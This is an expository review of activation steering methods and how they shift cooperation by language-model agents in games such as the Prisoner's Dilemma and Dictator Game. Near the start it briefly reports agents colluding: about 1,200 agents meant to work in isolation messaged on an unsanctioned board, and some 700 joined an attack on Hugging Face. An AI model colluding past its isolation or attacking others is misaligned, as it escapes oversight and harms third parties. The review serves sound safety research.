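# Comparing activation steering methods for cooperative and safe behaviour among language-model agents

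## How activation steering works and how cooperation between agents is measured

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. The model's weights, which are set during training, and its prompt stay the same. Researchers first tried the technique on single models, to change the topic or tone of their writing. They have since tried it on models acting as agents that interact with other agents, hoping to make them more cooperative or safer. Several methods exist for finding the right alteration, and they differ in how much they shift behaviour and how much else they disturb, so a comparison has to measure both.

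### Agents and two opposite failures

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the results and adapts its later actions. A language-model agent consists of a model and a harness, which is ordinary code that writes the model's prompt, reads its answer, calls outside tools, records what has happened and starts the next turn. In experiments on cooperation, the harness usually just shows the model the rules of a game, takes a move from its answer and, if there is another round, adds the move to the record. Activation steering acts only on the model, so an experimenter can give two agents the same harness and instructions and steer only one of them.

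Researchers who study the safety of groups of agents worry both that agents will fail to cooperate when they should and that they will collude. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides failures to cooperate into miscoordination, where agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, and conflict, where their goals differ. Its third failure mode is collusion, and one of its case studies concerns pricing algorithms in the German retail petrol market. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes collusion more broadly, as agents coordinating to get round safety constraints that apply to each of them individually. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, reports a real case from July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked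 in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A steering vector that makes an agent readier to go along with its partners may help with the first of these two failures and worsen the second, so a higher cooperation rate can be unsafe. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of price collusion among model-run firms, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem in the field.

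### What happens at one layer

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a small model used in several of the experiments, has 32 layers. In GPT-2-XL, an older model, each list has 1,600 numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called the activation, written h.

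Each layer computes an output from the current activation and adds it to that activation. The running total is called the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the residual-stream vector at a token after a given layer as the sum of the token's input embedding (its starting list of numbers) and the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for each possible next token.

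Later layers work from this running total, so a change made halfway up carries through to the output. The basic intervention is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a list of numbers the same length as h, and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the activation towards the behaviour that v represents, and a negative α pushes it away. For example, in a toy model whose activations have three numbers, if h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v = (0, 1, 0) and α = 2, then h′ = (0.2, 1.0, 0.5). The remaining layers then run unchanged on h′ instead of h.

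Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of activation steering in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They recorded GPT-2-XL's activations on the word "weddings" and on a blank, then subtracted the blank's activations from those for "weddings". They added the difference to the model's activations while it continued other text. Adding it at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

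Clamping is similar to adding a vector, but it sets the activation's component along v to a fixed value c, whatever that component was before. For a vector of length one, the formula is h′ = h + (c − v·h)v, where v·h is the existing component. In the toy example, clamping to 2 gives (0.2, 2.0, 0.5). Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) use both operations on Llama-3-8B in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They add a vector at layers 20, 22 and 24 for every token, and they clamp at layer 22 for the last token only.

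The equation leaves the layer, the tokens and the strength open, and these choices differ between papers. Reported strengths are also on different scales, so an α of 10 in one paper is not necessarily a stronger push than an α of 3 in another. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, multiply the vector by up to 5 in either direction without normalizing its length. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, first scale the vector to length one. Sadeghi and Becker multiply by the length of h itself, which is useful because the size of activations varies greatly between models. They found that the average variance of an activation's entries, within one class of texts, is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so a push that overwhelms the first model would have no visible effect on the second.

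Adding one fixed direction can change something as abstract as generosity, and the usual explanation is that models represent many concepts as directions in the space of activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as examples. This explanation is incomplete, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that nobody knows precisely why the methods work. Even when the direction is right, the same vector can have different effects in different contexts, because the change in the output depends on the activation that receives the vector and on what the later layers compute from the sum (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). The equation therefore specifies the change at one layer exactly but does not guarantee any particular effect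 on the generated text.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes a model's input by adding an instruction such as "act cooperatively", which the model may not follow. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, and the change persists until someone trains the model again or restores the old weights. Steering changes the model's activations as it runs, leaving the input and weights as they were, so an operator can turn it up, down or off between one token and the next.

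Steering also takes little compute once someone has a vector, and some vectors can be made quickly. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on 1,000 examples, but less than five minutes on one processor to compute a steering vector. Computing the vector is faster because it only requires running the model forwards. Fine-tuning also needs backward passes, which calculate how each weight contributed to the error.

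Operators can combine steering with prompting. Among several behaviours, Panickssery and colleagues studied willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat a set of 50 multiple-choice questions and recorded the average probability it assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. This was 0.22 with no intervention, 0.34 with a system prompt encouraging the behaviour, 0.39 with steering alone, and 0.54 with both. The two effects roughly added up, but the test covered only one model answering questions about coordination, with no second agent present. Steering is not always more effective than prompting. When Wu and colleagues asked two Gemma-2 models to work a given concept into their answers, prompting outperformed every steering method in the comparison.

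Unlike prompting, steering requires the ability to read and change a model's activations as it runs. Developers can do this with their own models, and anyone can do it with an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. Customers who access a model through a company's server can usually only send and receive text. The evidence on cooperation therefore comes largely from open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, most often with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and results for the largest commercial systems are scarce.

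### Where the vector comes from

Steering vectors come from four main sources. A mean-difference vector is the average activation on examples of a behaviour minus the average activation on examples of its opposite. This method is also called contrastive activation addition. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to detect a concept from activations, and researchers can reuse its weight vector as a steering vector. An optimised vector is trained directly by backpropagating a loss on the model's output through the model. An autoencoder feature is one of the many directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, without labelled examples, by reconstructing each activation from a small number of active features.

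Writers often call some of these methods "gradient-based", which causes confusion because three different practices in the steering literature use gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to change a set of numbers so that a score rises fastest. Most training in machine learning follows gradients in small steps.

Researchers can use gradients to fit a probe. They run the model on labelled texts and store the activations, after which they no longer need the model. They then look for the weight vector w that best predicts each label y from its stored activation h, by minimising the cross-entropy between y and sigmoid(h·w), where the sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradients adjust only w, and the fitting does not take into account what the model would do if someone added w to its activations.

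Training an optimised vector requires running the language model at every step. In the version that Wu and colleagues describe, the procedure adds the vector v to each token's activation h, then adjusts v to raise the steered model's log-probability of a set of target responses. This is the sum of log P(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x; h ← h + v) over the tokens yₜ of those responses, where x is the prompt. The gradient passes back from the output through the model's layers to v, while the weights stay frozen. This takes more computation than fitting a probe, but the loss measures the model's behaviour directly.

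Gradients can also do their work at run time, with no fixed vector at all. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train a small non-linear classifier g on stored activations. While the model is generating text, they compute how the classifier's score would change with the current activation and move the activation that way:

h′ = h − α∇ₕL(g(h))

The loss L falls as the classifier's score for the wanted behaviour rises, and ∇ₕL is its gradient with respect to the activation. This gradient depends on the activation, so the direction of the push differs from one activation to the next. If the classifier were linear, with the raw score w·h, the gradient of that score would be w everywhere, and the method would amount to adding a probe's weight vector. Computing gradients at run time therefore helps only when the classifier is non-linear.

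The literature has not kept these senses of "gradient-based" separate. A 2023 survey table by Turner and colleagues puts run-time classifiers and trained vectors under one heading, "per-query gradient-based search". *ORBIT* (2026) uses "gradient-based" for run-time probe gradients in one passage and for a training phase in another. A 2025 proposal for comparing steering methods on agents, which followed a hackathon experiment with autoencoder features in the Prisoner's Dilemma, refers to "gradient-based methods like linear probes", which blurs the first two senses. The distinction affects what results to expect, because a probe is trained to detect a behaviour, and a direction that detects a behaviour well does not necessarily change it.

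### The games

Most experiments on cooperation use tasks from economics. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos give each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

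In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does: 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Yet both players would score more if they both cooperated, earning 3 points each instead of 1. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos have their agents play 50 rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Sun and Zhang's agents play a single round in which mutual defection earns 0 points, so cooperation rates in the two studies reflect different incentives to defect.

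Three other games measure how players share money. In the Dictator Game, one player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely self-interested player would give nothing, so researchers treat the amount given as a measure of altruism. In the Ultimatum Game, the first player proposes a split and the second accepts or rejects it. If the second rejects it, both get nothing, so a generous offer may reflect fairness or fear of rejection. In the Trust Game, the first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second decides how much to send back. The first player gains from sending money only if the second returns more than was sent.

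Unsteered models already differ a good deal in these games. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away 46.4% of its money on average in the Dictator Game, while people give about 28%. Qwen 2.5-7B gave $15 out of $100 in Sun and Zhang's version. A model's generosity can also vary between games. The same Llama model sent only 16.4% of its money as investor in the Trust Game. Steering results need to be compared with an unsteered baseline from the same model, game and prompt.

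### From moves to scores

The cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which an agent chooses the cooperative action. An agent's payoff is the number of points it collects. Exploitation occurs when one agent gains at the expense of another that keeps cooperating, and it shows up only when an experimenter reports each agent's payoff separately.

Nash distance measures how far a pair's play lies from the nearest equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos take the share of rounds in which each player chose each action, treat these shares as a point in space, and compute the straight-line distance to the closest Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the formula becomes simple. If the two players' cooperation rates are a and b, the distance is

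d = √(2a² + 2b²)

This gives 0 when both agents always defect and 2 when both always cooperate. Four patterns of play over 50 rounds, using the payoffs above, show how the scores relate.

| Pattern of play | Cooperation rates (A, B) | Total payoffs (A, B) | Nash distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 100%, 100% | 150, 150 | 2.00 |
| Both always defect | 0%, 0% | 50, 50 | 0.00 |
| A always cooperates, B always defects | 100%, 0% | 0, 250 | 1.41 |
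| A and B take turns cooperating | 50%, 50% | 125, 125 | 1.00 |

The last two rows have the same average cooperation rate, 50%, although A ends with nothing in one of them. Nash distance distinguishes those two rows, but it doesn't distinguish total exploitation from two agents that each cooperate in about 71% of rounds, since both score 1.41. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos warn that low values can also be misleading. In a game whose equilibrium requires each player to play each of two actions half the time, they observed pairs at a distance of 0.00 in which one player won every round, because the other followed a predictable pattern that happened to have the right frequencies. They conclude that such metrics are not safety evidence on their own.

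The score also depends on how the experimenter measures a move. Some experiments let the agents play and count their choices. Others stop the model just before it names a move and compare the probabilities of the two action words. On 100 prompts for the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3-8B gave "Defect" an average probability of 0.607, but "Defect" was its likelier answer every time. Steering that raised the probability of cooperation from 0.39 to 0.49 on all those prompts would look substantial when measured by probability, but would change no moves if the model always picked its likelier answer. Sun and Zhang also had another language model rate how altruistic the answer sounds, and found that this rating can differ from what the model chose.

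The names of the actions also affect how often models cooperate. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos labelled the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", three models of 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round against copies of themselves. With the labels "Circle" and "Square" and the same incentives, their cooperation rates fell to between 36% and 52%. The cooperation rate in the standard game therefore depends on both the incentives and the word "Cooperate", and a steering vector that raises the rate may be changing the model's response to either.

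### Measuring what else changed

A harder push generally moves behaviour further, up to the point where the model stops making sense, so one method can beat another simply because its experimenters chose a larger α. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker hold the side effects constant. They take a set N of neutral sentences from Wikipedia, which have nothing to do with the behaviour in question, and compare what the model predicts after each sentence x with and without steering:

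K = (1/|N|) Σ KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_T(·|x)), summed over the sentences x in N

Here p₀ is the unsteered model's probability distribution over the next token and p_T is the steered model's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For each possible token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the unsteered probability to the steered one and weights it by the unsteered probability, then adds up the results. K is the average divergence over all the sentences, in nats. If steering leaves every prediction on neutral text unchanged, K is 0.

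Suppose the unsteered model gives two words a probability of 50% each. If steering shifts them to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02 nats. If it shifts them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51 nats.

Sadeghi and Becker fix a small value of K for each model and concept, adjust the strength of every direction until it reaches that value, and then compare the effects on behaviour. This value sets the allowed level of side effects. Oozeer and colleagues instead raise α as far as they can before a judging model rates the output as incoherent, which allows any change that still reads well. K is stricter because it captures shifts in probability that no reader would notice. However, Sadeghi and Becker note that two interventions with equal K on neutral text may disrupt a particular task to different degrees. For example, a steered agent could predict Wikipedia sentences almost as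 before but misread a payoff table.

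## Steering with mean-difference vectors

Building a mean-difference vector takes two averages and a subtraction, with no training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use vectors of this kind, as did the two earlier studies they know of that steered language models in economic games. The results show that such a vector can change what a model chooses as well as how it talks. They are much weaker evidence that the vector represents cooperation itself, because it may instead represent a way of talking about cooperation or a preference for the word.

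### Building the vector

The method starts with pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun builds these pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question offers a choice between $10 now and $100 after a week. Braun runs Llama-2-7B-Chat on this question twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient answer, so the two inputs differ in a single token. Each time, Braun records the activation at that token after layer 13 of 32.

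If hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the wanted answer to question i and hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the opposite answer, the vector over n questions is

v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The mean-difference vector is the average difference between paired positive and negative activations, which equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one. Suppose a toy model has activations of three numbers. One question gives a positive activation of (1.0, 0.4, 0.2) and a negative activation of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and another gives (0.8, −0.2, 0.6) and (0.0, −0.1, 0.5). The differences are (0.8, −0.1, −0.1) and (0.8, −0.1, 0.1), and their average is v = (0.8, −0.1, 0). The third number is 0 because its two differences cancel.

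Averaging removes random variation between pairs but keeps all consistent differences between the two sets, including unintended ones. For example, if the patient answer were always option A, the vector would partly encode the letter A.

The average stabilises with fairly few pairs. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours from samples of different sizes and measured each one's cosine similarity to a vector built from 500 pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With 150 pairs, the similarity exceeded 0.95 for most behaviours.

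Sun and Zhang used whole passages instead of single letters. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. They gave the model each dilemma with five instructions encouraging altruism and five encouraging self-interest, for 500 combinations. GPT-4.1-mini scored every response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and they kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the self-interested one scored below 50. They then ran Qwen 2.5-7B over the responses, averaged the activations across all the tokens of each one, and took the difference between the altruistic and self-interested averages.

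A vector made this way captures differences in tone and vocabulary between the two sets of passages as well as a difference in choice. One of the altruistic instructions asks the model to "advocate for actions that support others' wellbeing", and the others ask it to emphasise or recommend generosity. The examples are therefore mostly advice to be generous, and none comes from a game.

Every layer yields its own vector, so the experimenter has to choose a layer. Sun and Zhang chose layer 20 of Qwen's 28 because steering there had stable and interpretable effects. Braun used layer 13 of Llama 2, following earlier work, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used layer 22 of Llama-3-8B's 32.

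During generation, the model adds αv to the activation at the chosen layer for each new token. If v keeps its original length, setting α to 1 moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. Sun and Zhang don't rescale v, so a strength of 3 in their experiments shifts the activation by three times the average difference between altruistic and self-interested responses. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos scale their vector to length one, so their α can't be interpreted this way.

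### Altruism in six games

Sun and Zhang tested their altruism vector in the Dictator, Ultimatum and Trust Games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two less familiar games. In the Overfishing game, two players each decide how many fish to take from a shared lake, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 between them. In the Apology game, the model has cost the other player $100 and chooses how much to pay in reparation. The model always acted as the first player, with no second agent to respond, and gave a short justification for each decision.

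Positive steering made the model give away more money in the Dictator, Ultimatum and Apology games, the three in which Sun and Zhang tracked this amount. The largest reported change was in the Dictator Game, where the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at strength 3, which is more than half the endowment and about twice what people typically give. The altruism rating rose fastest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the model had only two options in that game, and the rating mostly reflected how often it cooperated.

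Steering in the opposite direction worked poorly. It made the model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that the amounts offered in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions in the model's activations, in which case reversing an altruism vector would not produce a selfishness vector.

Their measurements on prompted, unsteered responses allow another explanation for the weak effect. They projected activations onto the altruism vector to measure how far each response lies in that direction. Instructions to be altruistic raised this measure, but instructions to be selfish left it about the same as with no instruction. If Qwen's default play is already self-interested, steering has little room to make it more so. That would explain a small effect but not a reversal, which occurs at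 strengths where the model's output was also becoming less coherent.

At high steering strengths in either direction, the responses became more alike, the stated reasoning sometimes contradicted the final decision, and the text occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Large positive strengths also produced grandiose language. Sun and Zhang therefore focus on strengths between −3 and 3.

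Within that range, steering also changed the reasons the model gave. In the Dictator Game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at strength −3, 0.2 times without steering and 0.02 times at strength 3. The word "kind" rose from 0 to 0.02 to 1.1 times per response. A vector averaged over whole passages of generous advice could be expected to change the model's wording in this way, and this change makes the model's stated reasons poor evidence of how far its choices have moved.

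The study covers one model of one size. Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini both to select the training examples and to rate the results, so any bias in how it judges altruism would affect both. The dollar amounts are less vulnerable to this bias because GPT-4.1-mini only extracted them from the responses. Sun and Zhang also report no comparison with random vectors of the same length, which would show how much adding any vector of that length changes the gifts.

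### Sounding forgiving and acting forgiving

The gap between what the model says and what it chooses first appears in the Apology game. As steering strength increased from 0 to 5, the altruism rating tripled, but the amount the model paid in reparation rose by only half.

The gap was wider when Sun and Zhang repeated the procedure for forgiveness. They tested the forgiveness vector on eight scenarios, and in most of them the other player has behaved badly before. In one, the other player kept everything the model had sent in an earlier Trust Game. In another, the other player has taken $15 more than its share of a common pool, and the model can pay $5 to make it lose $15. Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in every game. But in the Trust Game, punishment and partner-choice scenarios, the model's choices became less forgiving as the steering strength increased.

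The Trust Game responses suggest how this happened. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and dwell on what it could gain by investing. With strong forgiveness steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. GPT-4.1-mini rated this language as highly forgiving. The way Sun and Zhang built the vector may have contributed. Their positive examples came from instructions to emphasise second chances and reconciliation, which a model can follow by talking about repairing trust without risking any money.

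The ratings alone would have made forgiveness steering look like a success in all eight scenarios. In a group of agents, however, a partner's payoff depends on the money the steered agent sends, not on the explanation that comes with it.

Sun and Zhang also separated a model's own behaviour from its predictions about others. They built new vectors from responses that were optimistic or pessimistic about other people's altruism and forgiveness, then rewrote the games so that the model had to predict the other player's move, such as how much that player would give it in the Dictator Game. Steering with the new vectors moved these predictions further, and more consistently in the intended direction, than steering with the vectors for the model's own altruism and forgiveness.

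The distinction matters in games where the best move depends on what the other player does. An agent might refuse to cooperate because it is selfish or because it expects the other side to defect, and each case needs a different correction. Sun and Zhang raise the possibility of adjusting an agent's behaviour and its expectations independently. They compared only predictions, so their results do not show that a more trusting agent would cooperate more.

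### Pushing and clamping in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined one choice in one model, Llama-3-8B, much more closely. Their prompts describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players have defected for 5 to 24 rounds. They measure the choice by the probabilities the model assigns to "Cooperate" and "Defect", rescaled to sum to one. Without steering, the average probability of cooperating was 0.393.

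Adding the vector at strength −5 lowered this figure to 0.005. Positive strengths raised it to 0.509 at 5, 0.821 at 10 and 0.974 at 15, and it then stayed near 0.95 up to strength 40. But by strength 10 the model produced incoherent text ("BUT BE HUB CO") instead of continuing the prompt in ordinary English, and at 20 and above it repeated itself.

The rescaling hides this breakdown because it shows only which of the two words the model favours, not how likely the model is to write either of them. At strength 40, the model generated a string of identical non-Latin characters while the probability of cooperating was 0.953. The figure of 0.974 at strength 15 therefore comes from a model that could not have explained its move and might not have made one. The highest strength at which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos confirm coherent text is −5, which steers towards defection.

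Clamping worked better. As the clamped value increased from −30 to 30 in twenty steps, the probability of cooperating rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925. The text stayed fluent throughout, and at 30 the model continued the prompt with "Please make a decision, and we".

This result does not establish that clamping is gentler than adding. The clamp changed one token at one layer, whereas the addition changed every token at three layers, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos attribute the damaged text to the change at every position. The evidence of fluency is also slight because the continuations were only eight tokens long. None of these interventions was tested in an actual game, so nobody knows whether a clamped agent would keep cooperating over 50 rounds.

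Lekeas and Stamatopoulos think their findings explain why Sun and Zhang's negative steering was so weak: the model has an active tendency to cooperate, which a positive push amplifies and a negative push can only suppress. This explanation fits poorly with their own results for Llama-3-8B, where steering away from cooperation had the larger effect. A push of −5 lowered the probability of cooperating by 0.388, while a push of 5 raised it by only 0.116. Suppression would also not explain why strong negative steering made Qwen more generous.

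### What the direction represents

A vector that controls the choice might not represent cooperation, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested theirs by rebuilding it, comparing it with random directions and trying it in other games.

Three new vectors built from fresh samples of prompts pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.978 to one another. They were almost at right angles to the original vector, with cosine similarities of at most 0.016 in absolute value. The following table gives the probability of cooperating with each vector. Without intervention, the probability is 0.393.

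| Vector | Adding, strength −5 | Adding, strength 10 | Clamping at −30 | Clamping at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 | 0.821 | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| Rebuilt, sample A | 0.041 | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| Rebuilt, sample B | 0.018 | 0.464 | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| Rebuilt, sample C | 0.025 | 0.179 | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| Random 0 | 0.739 | 0.006 | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random 1 | 0.128 | 0.684 | 0.039 | 0.064 |
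| Random 2 | 0.566 | 0.188 | 0.858 | 0.038 |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the rebuilt vectors as nearly inert under clamping, although clamping along them could lower cooperation. It could barely raise it, and for two of the three vectors, even a clamp value of 30 left the model less cooperative than it was without intervention. Someone who followed the published recipe today would probably get one of these vectors rather than the one that works.

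A likely reason is how the paired prompts differ. In one prompt of each pair, both players have been defecting, and in the other the opponent has been cooperating, but Llama-3-8B favours "Defect" in both. The average difference between such prompts may therefore mostly encode what the opponent has been doing and contain little about what the model is about to do.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the effects of the random vectors erratic and inconsistent in sign, and conclude that only the original vector passes the clamping test. But the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. With the sign reversed, clamping along Random 2 raises the probability of cooperating from 0.038 to 0.858, which is nearly the range of the original vector, and Random 0 spans 0.111 to 0.786. Clamps of this size may disturb the choice along many directions. The original vector still has the widest range, and its curve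 rises at all twenty values, but the table of controls gives only the end points for the random directions. Full curves for the random directions would show whether the original vector is special or just the best of several.

The vector had mixed results in other games. In the Stag Hunt, two players each earn 4 points if both hunt a stag, a player who hunts a hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts a stag alone earns nothing. Steering in the direction that raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma made Llama-3-8B more likely to choose the hare. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count this as successful transfer, because the vector consistently affected a choice that used different words and so cannot simply encode the word "Defect". But hunting the stag is the cooperative choice, so the vector reduced cooperation in this game.

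In the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different venues, the vector had no graded effect at strengths up to 10 in either direction. At strength 20, choices shifted somewhat towards one venue, but the text had already broken down. In Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict in which one player wins by matching the other's choice, the vector did not reliably control choices.

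### The word "Cooperate"

The names of the actions are another reason for doubt. The three larger, unsteered models no longer cooperated in every round once the actions were renamed "Circle" and "Square". Lekeas and Stamatopoulos traced this to the labels by disguising the game in stages. They saw almost no change in the larger models when they removed a sentence stating the game's equilibrium, dropped the name "Prisoner's Dilemma", or changed the payoffs to others with the same structure. On six other social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, the same three models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

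Llama-3-8B, the model used for steering, behaved differently. It cooperated in 2% of rounds when the game was named as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its average cooperation rate rose to 51% when the game was described neutrally as a "two-player decision task" with the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" kept, and to 72% when "Circle" and "Square" replaced those words. Cooperation under both neutral descriptions varied widely between runs. The model's tendency to defect seems to depend on recognising the game.

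Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not report steering or clamping under neutral labels, but they did examine how the model's preference develops from layer to layer. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activation into word probabilities as though it came from the last layer. With the usual labels, the preference for "Cooperate" rises steeply in the late layers, reaching 0.952 at layer 30, then falls to 0.393 at the final layer. With the neutral labels "Circle" and "Square", the late rise disappears.

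They added and clamped their vector between layers 20 and 24, around where the late rise begins. If the vector works by strengthening a process that the word "Cooperate" sets off, it may do little in a negotiation or a shared task where nobody uses that word. Applying the unchanged vector to the Circle and Square version would test this directly, by showing whether the probability of the cooperative label goes up. So far, the results on Llama-3-8B show only control over a choice between two words in one setting.

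### An attempt to isolate one variable

A mean-difference vector contains everything that separates its two sets of examples, so one remedy is to identify the unwanted parts and subtract them. Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM’s Decision Making in Social Simulation*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B in a Dictator Game with $20 at stake. Across 1,000 trials, Ma randomly varied the model's assigned gender and age, whether the instructions were framed as giving or taking, and whether the two players would meet afterwards. Subtracting the average activation for male characters from the average for female ones therefore roughly cancelled the effects of the other three variables.

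Ma then removed any remaining overlap. If v₁ is the gender vector and v₂ is the age vector, the part of v₁ that does not lie along v₂ is

v₁ − (v₁·v₂ / ‖v₂‖²) v₂

where ‖v₂‖ is the length of v₂. The same subtraction deals with the other variables. Ma also built a decision vector, the average activation when the model gave $10 minus the average when it gave nothing. The vector that Ma finally added to the model's activations was the part of the cleaned gender vector that lies along this decision vector.

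This last step undoes the earlier ones, because the part of any vector that lies along the decision vector is a multiple of the decision vector. Starting from age instead of gender would give the same direction with a different length and perhaps a different sign. The intervention therefore pushed towards or away from giving and contained nothing specific to gender.

Ma tested 1,891 settings, combining 61 strengths from −30 to 30 with each of 31 layers, and ran 1,000 trials per setting. A regression coefficient measured how much more likely a female character was than a male one to give something. It was statistically significant in 320 settings (16.9%). All but five of those coefficients were positive, even though many of the settings used negative strengths, and the correlation between strength and coefficient was below 0.05. Ma attributes the lack of pattern to complex interactions inside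 the model, but still concludes that the method can substantially change how variables such as gender affect the model's decisions.

Chance explains these numbers at least as well. Without steering, the coefficient was 0.211, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.153 to 0.575, which implies a standard error of about 0.19. If 0.211 were the true value and steering did nothing, about a fifth of repeated experiments of this size would produce a significant coefficient, nearly always a positive one. The number of trials in which the model correctly worked out both players' final holdings also varied about as much as chance would predict, with a standard deviation of 15.3 between settings compared with an expected 15.4. If steering was having any effect, it should have disturbed something at strength 30. Ma's study is useful for its method of randomising the other variables, but it provides little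 evidence that these vectors changed the model's generosity.

### Predicting which vectors will fail

Mean-difference vectors are much more reliable for some behaviours than for others. Braun investigated why, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, ethics, politics and potentially dangerous behaviour. For each test question, Braun measured how much steering changed the model's raw score for the answer that showed the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. A vector is effective if this change is large, and reliable if the change is rarely in the wrong direction. Steering can shift individual questions the wrong way even when its average effect is positive.

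Two properties of the training examples predicted how large the steering effect was and how often steering backfired, and both can be computed before anyone steers the model. One is how well the differences between paired examples agree in direction. Braun measured this by calculating the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average of all the differences. The average represents the differences well when most of them point roughly the same way, but it is short and resembles few of them when they point in many directions. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

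The other property is how cleanly the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two averages and computed

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected positive and negative activations and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. Suppose the means lie at 1 and −1. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and many negative examples already lie further along than typical positive ones. A fixed push then suits some activations and not others. Higher values of d′ also went with stronger and more reliable steering.

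Braun suggests that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction describes the behaviour well. Braun set out to explain earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found that behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2 tended to be hard to steer in a Qwen model too. This supports the idea that the trouble lies more with the behaviour than with the model.

Rewriting the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included an explicit instruction, worked examples or a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but performed about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. A change of direction is therefore not alarming by itself, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had a more serious problem because their new vectors also lost most of the original's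 control over the choice.

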